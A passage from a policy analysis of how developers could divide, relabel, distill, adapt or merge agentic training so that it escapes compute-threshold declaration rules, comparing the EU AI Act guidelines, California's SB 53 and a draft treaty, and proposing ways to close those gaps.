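Stage names are just as unreliable. Yandex lists four stages for its model and calls the last one "Reasoning." A declaration copied from that list would not mention agents, but the Reasoning stage's 280 billion tokens include about 7 billion from agent sessions in simulated databases and about 1 billion from search sessions. The stage also includes software-engineering sessions and material from the company's own reinforcement learning runs. After the same fine-tuning, the model scored 31.0% on SWE-bench Verified without this stage and 54.2% with it. The agent data may explain only part of that gain, since the software-engineering data raised a similar score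 by 3 points in a separate experiment.

Other developers put agent data into mid-training. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) gives GLM-5, Step 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 as examples. Agent sessions made up 10% of the 65.4 billion tokens used to mid-train Nemotron 3.5 Super. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a recipe with 39.4 billion tokens of agent sessions. In an early sample, about a third of the sessions had more than 20 turns.

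The effects of mid-training on tool use can last through later training. In *MidTool* (2026), models with this mid-training earned higher rewards at the start of reinforcement learning than models without it. The models without it nearly caught up in the training environment but still did worse on outside tests of tool use.

Mid-training alone can produce a working agent. One version in *daVinci-Dev* learned from human code changes and from real agent sessions, both successful and failed. Without later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, it solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, more than Kimi-Dev did as an agent. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this mid-training took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the invented rule's threshold. The rule would not have applied to a larger run either, because the model learned by predicting text and received no rewards.

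Reinforcement learning can also come earlier than the usual order suggests. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use it in the last phase of pre-training. The model reads ordinary text, writes a short thought, and then predicts the next token. Its reward is:

r = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the token that comes next, and p̄ is the probability that a slightly older, averaged copy of the model assigns to that token without the thought. The reward is positive when the thought helps. On a model with 1.7 billion weights, training with this reward raised the average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pre-training on the same text raised it to 30.9. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) similarly turns next-token prediction into a reasoning task with rewards.

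*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to unfinished models at several points in pre-training. It worked very early, and often matched the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. None of these three methods is agentic, since they use no tools and no environment. But they show that "pre-training" can now include rewards, and a developer could try agentic tasks at the same point.

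That timing would matter under MIRI's draft treaty. Scher and colleagues define pre-training to include "reinforcement-based optimization" if it happens before any adaptation to a task or domain. The draft forbids post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, but its limit for other training runs is 10²⁴ FLOP. An agentic run of 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP would therefore be illegal as post-training but might be legal as part of a small model's pre-training. Inspectors could reply that practice on agent tasks is itself an adaptation, though a developer whose tasks covered many fields could argue that it is not. Relabeling would do limited damage, because inspectors would see the code and data either way and would not have to rely on the developer's label.

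### Concealment and accident

A developer could use any of these labels to hide agentic training, but the research shows no sign that these teams did. Yandex's engineers describe the agent data in their "Reasoning" stage at length, and Yang and colleagues explain their simulated sessions in detail. Stage names have become less informative because developers now mix several kinds of data in one stage. An inspector who treated every odd label as evidence of deceit would accuse many honest developers.

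It is less clear how easily an honest developer could produce an agent by accident. In *daVinci-Dev*, training on human code changes alone did not produce a working agent, even when the researchers arranged the changes to resemble an agent's work. Without fine-tuning, the model worked as an agent only when they added real agent sessions. Kimi-Dev also needed recorded sessions, though about 100 helped a lot. Reasoning training seems to bring a model close to being an agent, and a small amount of agent data can then make it one.

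The recordings of Claude that Yang and colleagues used were public, so a developer who collects text and code in bulk could pick up similar files without noticing. The previous section suggested a wider duty to declare any training on material from multi-step episodes with tools. That duty would cover this case if it applied to every stage of training, including pre-training. Developers would have to search their data before making a declaration, and since no search of trillions of tokens will find everything, the rule should specify how thorough the search must be.

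## Can training be divided so that no single run has to be declared?

Under the invented rule, a developer can divide training so that no single run has to be declared. The rule applies to any agentic reinforcement learning run above 10²³ FLOP. The developer in the running example could do its agentic training as four runs of 6 × 10²² FLOP, each starting from the weights the last one produced. No run would reach the threshold, although the four together would use 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP and could produce much the same model as one long run. A developer might also split training without intending to avoid declaration, since teams stop and restart training to fix faults or move to other machines.

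### The unit of account

Whether the developer has to declare anything depends on what the rule adds up before comparing the result with the threshold.

| What the rule adds up | Amount in the example (FLOP) | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|
| Each agentic run | 6 × 10²² | No |
| All agentic training of one model | 2.4 × 10²³ | Yes |
| All training of one model | 4.56 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| All agentic training of models with the same pre-trained base | At least 2.4 × 10²³ | Yes |
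| All agentic training by the developer | At least 2.4 × 10²³ | Yes |

Adding up all of a model's training makes splitting it pointless, but the total is a poor indicator of agency. The model would have taken 4.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP even without its agentic stage, so the developer would have to declare it either way. A running total of agentic training alone suits the rule's purpose better. That total would reach 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the end of the second run, and the developer would become obliged to declare partway through that run.

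### Cumulative counts in three texts

The AI Act's threshold already applies to cumulative training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, quote a recital of the Act that includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. The Commission's first working paper left providers one way to restart the count, because changes to their own model could create a new model. The final guidelines removed that option, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that it will. A provider that planned from the start to cross the threshold over four runs therefore could not wait until the last run to notify.

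The running example would still not require notification, because its 4.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP is less than half of the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Even above the threshold, total compute would be a poor way to find agentic training. Orrick notes that providers may estimate the total within a 30% margin of error, and 30% of the example's total is more than five times the agentic stage. The margin does not entitle a provider to leave out a stage, but a total without the agentic stage would be only about 5% too low, and an inspector could not tell this from an ordinary estimation error.

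SB 53 also counts compute by model. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, includes compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. Dividing the reinforcement learning into several runs would therefore not lower the model's total. However, the total in the example is already under 5% of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

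MIRI's draft treaty has lower thresholds and applies them to each run. Scher and colleagues intend its ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP to apply to models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. They estimate that 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP existed in mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, so a treaty cannot stop people from using them, but it can try to stop large modifications. If the example's pre-trained model were one of them, the ban would cover the agentic stage done as a single run, but not split into four runs that are judged separately.

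Each of those four runs exceeds the draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP, so none would be secret. Inspectors would receive the code and data for each run and could notice that the same model was being trained again. They could also argue that four sessions on one set of weights are a single "process" under the draft's definition of a training run. The drafters could settle this by stating that the compute used in such sessions is added together.

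A low reporting threshold makes division more laborious, since the developer would need at least 24 runs to keep each one at or below 10²² FLOP. But it also covers much smaller facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Developers may also be able to spread large training runs over hardware in several places. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing as countermeasures.

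### Whether rollouts count

In reinforcement learning, the model produces rollouts, and the training software then uses them to update the weights. Both steps use computation, but producing rollouts is a form of inference, which means running a model without changing it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the AI Act's threshold, the United Kingdom's emerging code and the revoked American Executive Order 14110 mentions inference. A developer could therefore argue that only the updates are training.

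Counting only the training updates can leave out most of the computation. By the usual estimates, generating one token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, generating rollouts takes a quarter of the computation. But developers often discard rollouts. In GRPO, for example, a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail has advantages of zero, so the model learns nothing from it. A developer that discards four rollouts in five generates five tokens for each one it trains on, and generation then takes 10 of every 16 operations. If the example's agentic stage worked this way, counting only the updates would reduce its total from 2.4 × 10²³ to 9 × 10²² FLOP, and the developer could do the whole stage in one run without reaching the threshold.

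The case for counting rollouts is strongest under the EU guidelines. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025) summarizes training compute as all computation that contributes directly to updating the weights, including the generation of synthetic data. A rollout fits the description of synthetic data because a model generates it for its own training. The guidelines also count private synthetic data that the provider later discards, which would cover failed rollouts. They exempt publicly accessible synthetic data. A provider that published its rollouts might try to use this exemption, so a declaration rule should limit the exemption to data that someone else generated.

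The wording of SB 53 and of MIRI's draft naturally includes rollouts too, since reinforcement learning requires them, but neither text mentions them by name.

The method of measurement can settle the question in practice. The EU guidelines allow a provider to estimate computation from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that speed they achieved. A provider adds up C for each block of training. Because the formula depends on how long the chips ran, it counts rollouts if the provider includes the chips that generated them. The guidelines' other method estimates compute from the model's architecture and the number of tokens. If a provider counts only the tokens used for updates, this estimate omits the compute used to generate rollouts.

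*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a hardware count of this kind for a model built by Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal and tax information. The total was 4.60 × 10²³ FLOP, about 44% of it from two stages of reinforcement learning. Part of this reinforcement learning had the model carry out research over many turns with search tools, so an inspector might well call it agentic. The count does not list rollouts separately. It divides the chips in each stage into those used for training, which presumably include the ones that produced rollouts, and those that ran the language models judging the output.

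The invented rule might apply to the second of these stages only if the judges' compute is counted. Chen and colleagues estimated that the stage used 1.40 × 10²³ FLOP for training and 2.00 × 10²² for the judges. But they were unsure of the chips' utilization, which they put at 56%, give or take 19 percentage points. At the low end of that range, the stage would come to about 9.2 × 10²² FLOP without the judges and 1.05 × 10²³ with them.

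### Teachers, reward models and failed experiments

Much of the computation behind a model never updates that model's weights. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to mimic a larger "teacher". *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and members of a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Epoch AI argues that current policies typically count only the student's training.

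Lawyers at DLA Piper read the EU guidelines differently. Their article *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) states that a provider that distills a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP must take the original model's computation into account. If they are right, distillation does not reset the European count. The disagreement matters for agentic training because a student model can learn from recordings of an agent and have no agentic reinforcement learning of its own to declare. A developer often can't know how much computation went into another company's model, but it can still name the teacher model. If the developer trained the teacher itself, it should also declare the computation used.

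Reward models, which score a model's output during reinforcement learning, raise the same problem. Training one can require millions of sample responses. Epoch AI considers this computation invisible under current rules, even though the quality of the scoring strongly affects what the model learns. The Thomson count includes the computation used to run the judges but not to train them. It also omits the training of Qwen3.5-397B, the open model that Chen and colleagues started from. They call their figure "end-to-end", which is accurate only for the work they did themselves.

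Failed experiments are the largest omission. In a separate comparison of research budgets, Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for less than half of research and development spending on computation at all three companies it studied, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes testing four learning rates in parallel for supervised fine-tuning, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. If only one version survived, three-quarters of the 36,864 chip-hours used did not contribute directly to the final weights.

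The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, an industry body's recommendations, would leave discarded versions of a model out of the compute count because the final model does not include what they learned. Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that this invites gaming. They propose seven accounting principles to limit such gaming, avoid discouraging safety work and let companies and countries apply the rules consistently. They would count the computation spent on teacher models and on preparing data. Concern for safety work is a reason for some exclusions, because a developer just below a threshold would have a reason to run fewer safety tests if those tests counted toward it.

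For agentic training, both positions are partly right. An abandoned experiment that contributed nothing to the final model is not part of how that model became an agent. But a developer might discard an agent's weights and still train the final model on its recordings. A declaration rule could include a discarded version whenever its weights, outputs or scores were used to make the declared model. The developer would have to record where its data came from, but the wider duty to declare agent data would require that anyway.

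### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

A cost figure published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek is correct but can mislead readers who overlook what it excludes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the following costs, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
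| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The report states clearly that this figure covers only the official training of the model and excludes earlier research and experiments. Others then repeated the figure without that qualification. The introduction to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for example, gives about $5.6 million as the cost of training V3 and calls it one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. Readers could easily mistake the cost of the final run for the cost of developing the model.

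An omission from the post-training line matters more for declarations. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly with the help of a model from its R1 series, but the table covers only V3's own official training, so it leaves out the compute used to train that model. An inspector who saw 5,000 chip-hours of post-training might conclude that V3 had learned very little after pre-training.

A final training run can cost far less than the whole development effort. Chen and colleagues put the final run of their larger Thomson model at under $450,000 and total development at about $40 million, although the total includes salaries, outside experts and research that they can reuse. To keep such figures from being misread, a declaration form could require the developer to list what each figure excludes beside it.

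### Counting fine-tuning above 15%

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer whose existing model was trained with less computation than a legal threshold. Training a better model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer could fine-tune the existing model instead. The fine-tuning would be below the threshold by itself, but the fine-tuning and original training together would exceed it. Executive Order 14110, which required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting it when it exceeds 15% of the original computation.

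One study of what fine-tuning does inside a model found that it enhances the model's existing workings without fundamentally altering them, and another found that it rarely changes the underlying capabilities. This supports leaving small amounts of fine-tuning uncounted, which also spares ordinary users of a model a lot of paperwork.

The rule was not designed for agentic training and would work badly for it. In the running example, preference optimization, reasoning training and agentic training together take 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 14% of pre-training compute, so the developer would be just under the limit without dividing anything. The agentic stage alone is 6%, and each of its four runs is 1.5%. With a larger pre-trained model, the same agentic training would be an even smaller percentage, although the larger model might well become the more capable agent.

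The evidence that small amounts of later training change little has also weakened. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1 by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o. In its comparison, GPT-4o answered 48% of a set of hard science questions correctly and o1 answered 77%, though some of the gain came from o1 using more computation to answer each question. Epoch AI guesses that the added training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training computation, so the 15% rule might not have counted it. The rule would have counted the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which took about a fifth as much computation as pre-training and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. DLA Piper's lawyers report cases in which modest fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on a model's abilities, and for this reason they doubt the EU's one-third rule for downstream modifiers.

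A fixed threshold for total agentic training compute would avoid the problem with percentages. The total could cover all agentic training of a model and of the earlier versions it was built from, including every rollout the developer generated. The four runs would then count together as 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, regardless of the size of the pre-trained model or the length of the pauses between runs.

### Detecting divided runs

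A better count works only if someone can check that the developer included every run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes have no independent technical way to verify that developers have disclosed all relevant runs. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also discusses the difficulty of verifying undeclared runs.

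Companies that rent out computing power could help detect developers who split or modify their workloads to avoid regulation. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist call this "structuring", the term for splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. They work out which forms it could take and derive a way to detect it, based on assumptions about what cloud providers can observe. They conclude that detection is likely feasible.

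That conclusion depends on the assumptions about cloud providers and is easier to accept for one provider than for several. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that a single provider can fairly easily spot a run divided among its own data centers because it has all the relevant records. When a customer uses several providers, each has only some of the records, and they have trouble combining them. A regulator could collect the records itself, but it would need legal authority and a way to recognize the same customer under different names.

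Even perfect records of this kind would mainly show how much computing a customer had done, not whether the model was practicing multi-step tasks or predicting text. A developer that owns its data centers would also have no outside provider to report on it. Detection at cloud providers is therefore most useful for identifying when to question a developer, for instance when it has declared one run of 6 × 10²² FLOP and the records suggest four.

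### Model families and whole programs

A developer could also divide the training among models. Suppose it makes four copies of its pre-trained model and gives each one 6 × 10²² FLOP of agentic training in a different field, such as programming or web research. No copy exceeds the invented rule's limit, even if the rule adds up all the runs on each model. This may be legitimate, since four specialists may be less worrying than one general agent, and customers may want them separately.

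Industry's preferred rule for families of models would make such training harder to find. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that when several versions of one pre-trained model exceed a threshold, the developer report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. It argues that reporting on every version would be very expensive and add little information. But the developer may choose how to measure "best", so it could pick a test of conversation, report a chat model and leave out an agent made from the same base. To catch agentic training, the rule would have to require a report on at least the version that received the most of it.

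The Thomson models show how giving a training stage its own name can remove it from a model's total. Before the main training, Chen and colleagues adjusted the Qwen model's values and named the result Snowdon. They describe Snowdon as a stage before Thomson, but they report its 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a separate table and leave it out of Thomson's total. The amount is tiny, and they disclose it. A rule that counted compute across a model's lineage would add the two figures.

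Counting all the computing in a developer's whole program would catch every kind of division. At a large company, though, the total would probably exceed 10²³ FLOP almost all the time, so crossing the threshold would reveal little about any one model. The total would be more useful as a check, because an inspector could compare it with the amounts the company had declared and ask about the difference. Epoch AI's finding on research budgets suggests that this difference would often be more than half of the research total, even at an honest company, because most of the computing goes to work other than final runs. Four undeclared runs of 6 × 10²² FLOP could easily go unnoticed among so many experiments unless the company kept a short record of each one.

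Counting agentic training across a model family is a reasonable compromise. In the example with four specialists, the total would be 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the developer would have to declare all four. Counting this way matters most if the developer can later merge the specialists' weights into one model with all their skills.

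## Can an agent be assembled from adapters and merged weights?

Suppose the developer with four specialists, each made with 6 × 10²² FLOP of agentic training, wants a single agent with all their skills. It can store what each specialist learned in an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model. It can also merge the specialists by doing arithmetic on their weights. Neither step requires another agentic run, so the invented rule would not require a declaration, although 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP of agentic training would have gone into the finished agent.

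### Adapters

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices, and full training can change every number in them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the leading way to make an adapter, leaves each matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, alongside it:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has d₁ rows and d₂ columns, then B has d₁ rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d₂ columns. The developer chooses r, the rank, and usually keeps it small. The adapter has r × (d₁ + d₂) weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072, less than 1% as many. After training, the developer can keep the adapter as a separate file or add γBA to W, which gives an ordinary model of the original size.

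Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares adapters with full training. In its reinforcement learning experiments, the company trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on two sets of mathematics problems. Adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training even at rank 1, where the adapter has only about 3 million weights. A larger experiment with another model and harder problems gave similar results.

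The company explains that reinforcement learning provides very little information per attempt. If each attempt yields about one bit, success or failure, then 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter has almost ten times that many weights. Adapters fall behind when the data exceed their capacity, as in training that resembles pre-training.

All these reinforcement learning tasks were mathematical, so they don't show that adapters match full training for agents. The argument about information should still apply when an agent receives one reward at the end of a long task. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) trained rank-16 adapters on multi-step tasks and roughly doubled a model's success rate, but did not compare them with full training. Models with equal scores can also differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*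 (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that adapters and full training produce weight matrices with very different structures.

Training an adapter takes about 67% of the computation of full training, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the company's experiments. The saving comes from the updates, which take about four operations per weight per token when the original weights are frozen, instead of six. Generating rollouts takes as much computation as before. If the running example's developer discarded four rollouts in five, an adapter would reduce its agentic stage only from 2.4 × 10²³ to about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, still well above the invented rule's threshold.

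An adapter kept as a separate file is a bigger problem for a declaration, because a developer could put all the agentic training into the adapter and truthfully state that the main model's weights had received none. One server can hold many adapters in memory and apply different ones to different requests. A declaration about "the model" should therefore cover every adapter that the developer supplies or runs with it.

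### Arithmetic on weights

Merging usually starts with several models trained from the same base. For each one, the developer subtracts the base's weights from the trained model's weights. The result, often called a task vector, records everything that training changed:

τ = θ − θ₀

Here θ₀ stands for all the base model's weights and θ for the trained model's. The developer combines the task vectors and adds the result to the base weights. The table shows an example with three invented weights, two specialists and four ways of combining their task vectors.

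| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Programming specialist | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| Web specialist | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.08 |
| Merge by adding the differences | 0.60 | −0.26 | 0.12 |
| Merge by averaging | 0.55 | −0.23 | 0.11 |
| Merge by TIES | 0.60 | −0.26 | 0.14 |
| Merge by RAM | 0.60 | −0.26 | 0.11 |

Only the programming specialist changed the first weight, so averaging halves that change. The two specialists moved the third weight in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel. TIES, a common method, first discards the smallest changes (none in this example). Where the remaining changes conflict, it keeps those in the direction with the larger total. RAM averages the changes to a weight when several specialists changed it, but keeps the full change when only one did.

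For four specialists with 8 billion weights each, all this takes less than 10¹¹ FLOP, about a trillionth of the invented rule's threshold.

### How well merged agents work

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced RAM, a method for merging agents, in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*. They merged three agents that other research groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One wrote code, one used tools and one answered questions about long documents. Over twelve tests, the base model averaged 48.70 and the best of the three agents averaged 57.77. A plain linear combination of the task vectors averaged 58.28, while RAM+, a version of RAM that also enlarges the weight changes the agents don't share, averaged 66.55.

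The plain method's average hides a serious loss on one test of tool calls, where the plain merge scored only 69.50, compared with 89.00 for the tool specialist and 91.00 for RAM+. Yuan and colleagues attribute such losses to dilution, in which averaging three models shrinks a change found in only one of them to a third of its size. Training had changed only 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, compared with 46.2% of the tool agent's and 54.3% of the document agent's. When the researchers shrank a specialist's unshared changes by the same amount as averaging does, its performance in its own field dropped sharply.

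Skills can combine in a merge even when they don't transfer by themselves. The coding agent matched the base model on one of the four tool tests and did worse on the other three. But in a second experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, Yuan and colleagues merged a mathematics agent, a search agent and a tool agent, and the merged model used tools better than the tool agent alone. They suggest that reasoning learned by the other two agents helped. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the mathematics agent from that of the search agent, so it is only weak evidence that reasoning carries over when weight differences are added.

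Yuan and colleagues did not compare their merges with a single model trained on all three fields. McClendon made that comparison, though with specialists that differed much less. McClendon trained two specialists from Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out everyday digital tasks, using the easiest tasks for one and tasks of medium difficulty for the other. McClendon also trained a third model on both sets of tasks together.

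| Model | Tasks completed | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.6% | – |
| Specialist in easy tasks | 12.5% | 0.379 |
| Specialist in medium tasks | 13.7% | 0.523 |
| TIES merge | 14.3% | 0.446 |
| RAM+ merge | 15.5% | 0.459 |
| Joint training | 16.1% | 0.539 |

With only 168 test tasks, the differences in how many tasks the trained models completed could easily be due to chance. The jointly trained model did significantly better than both merges on partial credit, which measures how many of a task's checks the agent passed. McClendon cautions against giving this result much weight, because each model came from a single training run and the medium-task specialist beats the merges on one measure but not the other. The merges' partial credit was closer to the average of the two specialists than to the score of whichever specialist did better on each task. The experiment suggests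 that merging can recover most of what joint training achieves, at a small scale and within one kind of task.

Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation*, compared merging with joint training across more varied fields. They trained agents to search the web, read documents and retrieve facts from a fixed collection, using 4,500 recorded sessions for each. They tried 26 merging methods in three settings: a model with 30 billion weights, one with 4 billion, and the larger model trained with adapters. Only RegMean++ kept pace with joint training in all three. It uses a small amount of unlabeled data to work out how to combine each weight matrix.

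Joint training lowered the combined score on a mathematics competition and a programming test by 3.5 to 20.7 points, depending on the setting, while some merging methods preserved those skills better. Training one model on the three fields in succession was much worse, and by the end its accuracy on web tasks had dropped by 74% from its level just after web training. A developer who divides agentic training into successive runs in different fields might have the same problem, which is a practical reason to train specialists separately and merge them.

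Merged agents also have problems that are less likely in ordinary chat models. *ARM* (2026) reports that results vary between merging methods and that merging interferes with behavior that matters over many turns. The merged model's own actions can also lead it into situations that its specialists did not encounter. *BACAM* (2026), which merges agents one at a time as they arrive, addresses this by adjusting the mixture using sessions the merged model produced.

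### Specialists as ordinary engineering

Companies merge agents for reasons unrelated to declarations. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates computers by looking at the screen. ByteDance ran separate reinforcement learning for web research, general website tasks, games and other fields, all from the same starting model, then took a weighted average of the resulting weights. According to ByteDance, training on all the fields together would be unstable and too expensive because they differ so much in their actions and task length. On tasks that required several skills, the merged model did almost as well as the best specialist in each field.

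Ant Group's *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) presents merging as the last of four training stages. The company first trained three specialist models, one to find items on a screen, one to use websites and one to use phones. It trained the website and phone specialists with online reinforcement learning on whole sessions, which is agentic training. It then compared the 30-billion-weight merged model with the specialists on two tests.

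| Model | Finding items on screen (ScreenSpot-Pro) | Phone tasks (AndroidWorld) |
|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 71.0% | 75.5% |
| Weighted average | 68.1% | 73.2% |
| TIES merge | 69.6% | 77.6% |

The merge let users install one model instead of three, and the company didn't have to train a combined model from scratch. Both companies describe the specialists' training in detail. But under a rule that covered only the last stage, either could truthfully write "weight merging" and report a negligible amount of computation.

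### Whether merging counts as training

Averaging weights changes a model and may give it abilities that none of its parts had, but it involves no examples, rewards or attempts at a task, so it is clearly not an agentic reinforcement learning run under the invented rule. The rule would work better if it attributed the training of every part to the assembled model, whether or not the merge itself counted as training.

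The European Commission's guidelines require a provider that merges or averages weights, or starts from existing ones, to include the computation used to train those weights in the new model's cumulative count. But they let a provider that uses distillation leave out the computation used to train the teacher model, although DLA Piper reads them the opposite way. A developer could therefore lower its total by distilling the four specialists into a student model instead of merging them.

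The clause on merging does not specify how to count a base that several parts share. In the running example, adding the full compute of four specialists would give about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the AI Act's threshold, but this counts the same pre-training four times. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend counting the shared base once and adding each specialist's own training. That gives 4.24 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. They also caution that the compute behind merged models can grow faster than their capabilities, so a strict count could discourage a useful technique.

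Even a correct total would not show that the added training was agentic. The guidelines' broad definition of a model's lifecycle, which includes all of a provider's later development, is more helpful. The Commission adopted it partly because merging makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If a declaration rule used that definition, all four specialists' agentic training could count toward one model, provided one company had done all the work.

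The definition of a training run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is more open to dispute. It requires learning or search, and a fixed average of weights involves neither. But developers rarely settle on the first average they try. Yuan and colleagues tested five settings of one number in their formula, and a lawyer could reasonably call that a search. The method in *BACAM* learns from multi-step sessions, for each weight, how much of each new agent to include. That is training in any ordinary sense, although the method's name refers only to merging.

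Counting a merge as a training run would achieve little under the draft, because an ordinary merge uses far less compute than the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. As with divided runs of a single model, inspectors would see each specialist's training, but no specialist would reach the draft's post-training limit on its own. The drafters could close this gap by applying the limit to the combined post-training of all the parts.

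### Parts from different makers

Yuan and colleagues merged agents from three research groups, none of which needed to know about the merge. If a declaration rule had applied, each group could have declared its own agent fully and truthfully, and Yuan and colleagues could have truthfully declared that they had done no reinforcement learning.

European law only partly covers such cases. If a consortium commissions a model and puts it on the market, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider. Unrelated makers have no coordinator. Someone who merges their work is more likely to be a downstream modifier, who becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, an indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the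 running example, the four specialists' agentic training used only 6% of the base model's pre-training compute, even if the person merging them has to count all of it. The Commission could still find the change significant, but the compute figure would not prompt an inquiry.

The company or person who assembles and releases the final model is the best choice to declare it, because they may be the only one who knows what went into it. They can identify the parts even if they don't know how other makers trained them. A merged model also has fewer possible sources than its makers might suggest, since most merging methods need parts with the same architecture. *ARM*, for example, requires the models to share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. It also requires access to their weights, so it cannot merge a model offered only as an online service.

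### Listing and testing the parts

A declaration for an assembled model should list the base model, every adapter, and every set of weights that went into a merge. For each one, it should state who made it, the exact version, and the amount and kind of training it received, including any agentic training. It should also give the merging formula, the proportions, and any data or tests used to choose them.

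An inspector who has the parts can check much of this list by repeating the merge, which takes little computation. The result should match the released weights apart from small rounding differences. A larger mismatch would point to an undeclared part or to further training after the merge. Some methods drop changes at random, so the developer would also have to supply the random seed, the number needed to reproduce those choices. This check cannot show that the history given for each part is true, because the merge would still match if a specialist's maker did not disclose its agentic training.

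The inspector must also test the assembled model, because it could perform better or worse than tests of its parts suggest. Ant Group's merged agent did better on phone tasks than the phone specialist when the company merged the weights with TIES, but worse when it used a weighted average. The tests should include long sessions in which the model has to deal with the consequences of its own actions.

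Adapters make complete testing harder because a developer can combine them. Ten adapters allow 1,023 combinations, too many for an inspector to test thoroughly. The rule could require tests of the combinations the developer offers, and a new declaration before it offers another. For a public part with no known training history, the developer should have to write "unknown" instead of leaving the entry blank, so that the inspector knows to test the assembled model as a possible agent.

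## Does training after certification or release have to be declared?

A declaration describes a model on a particular date, and developers often continue training after that date. Suppose the developer in the running example files its declaration after the third stage, obtains certification for a model trained with 4.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and starts the agentic stage a month later. The declaration was true and complete when filed, and the invented rule does not require another. If the developer instead releases the weights and another company carries out the agentic stage, the developer's declaration stays accurate permanently.

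No regulator certifies models in this way yet, but European law already treats these two situations very differently. California law covers at least the first.

### When the original developer trains further

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run and including all later development by the provider, or by a contractor on the provider's behalf. The agentic stage in the example would therefore count as a change to an existing model rather than a new one.

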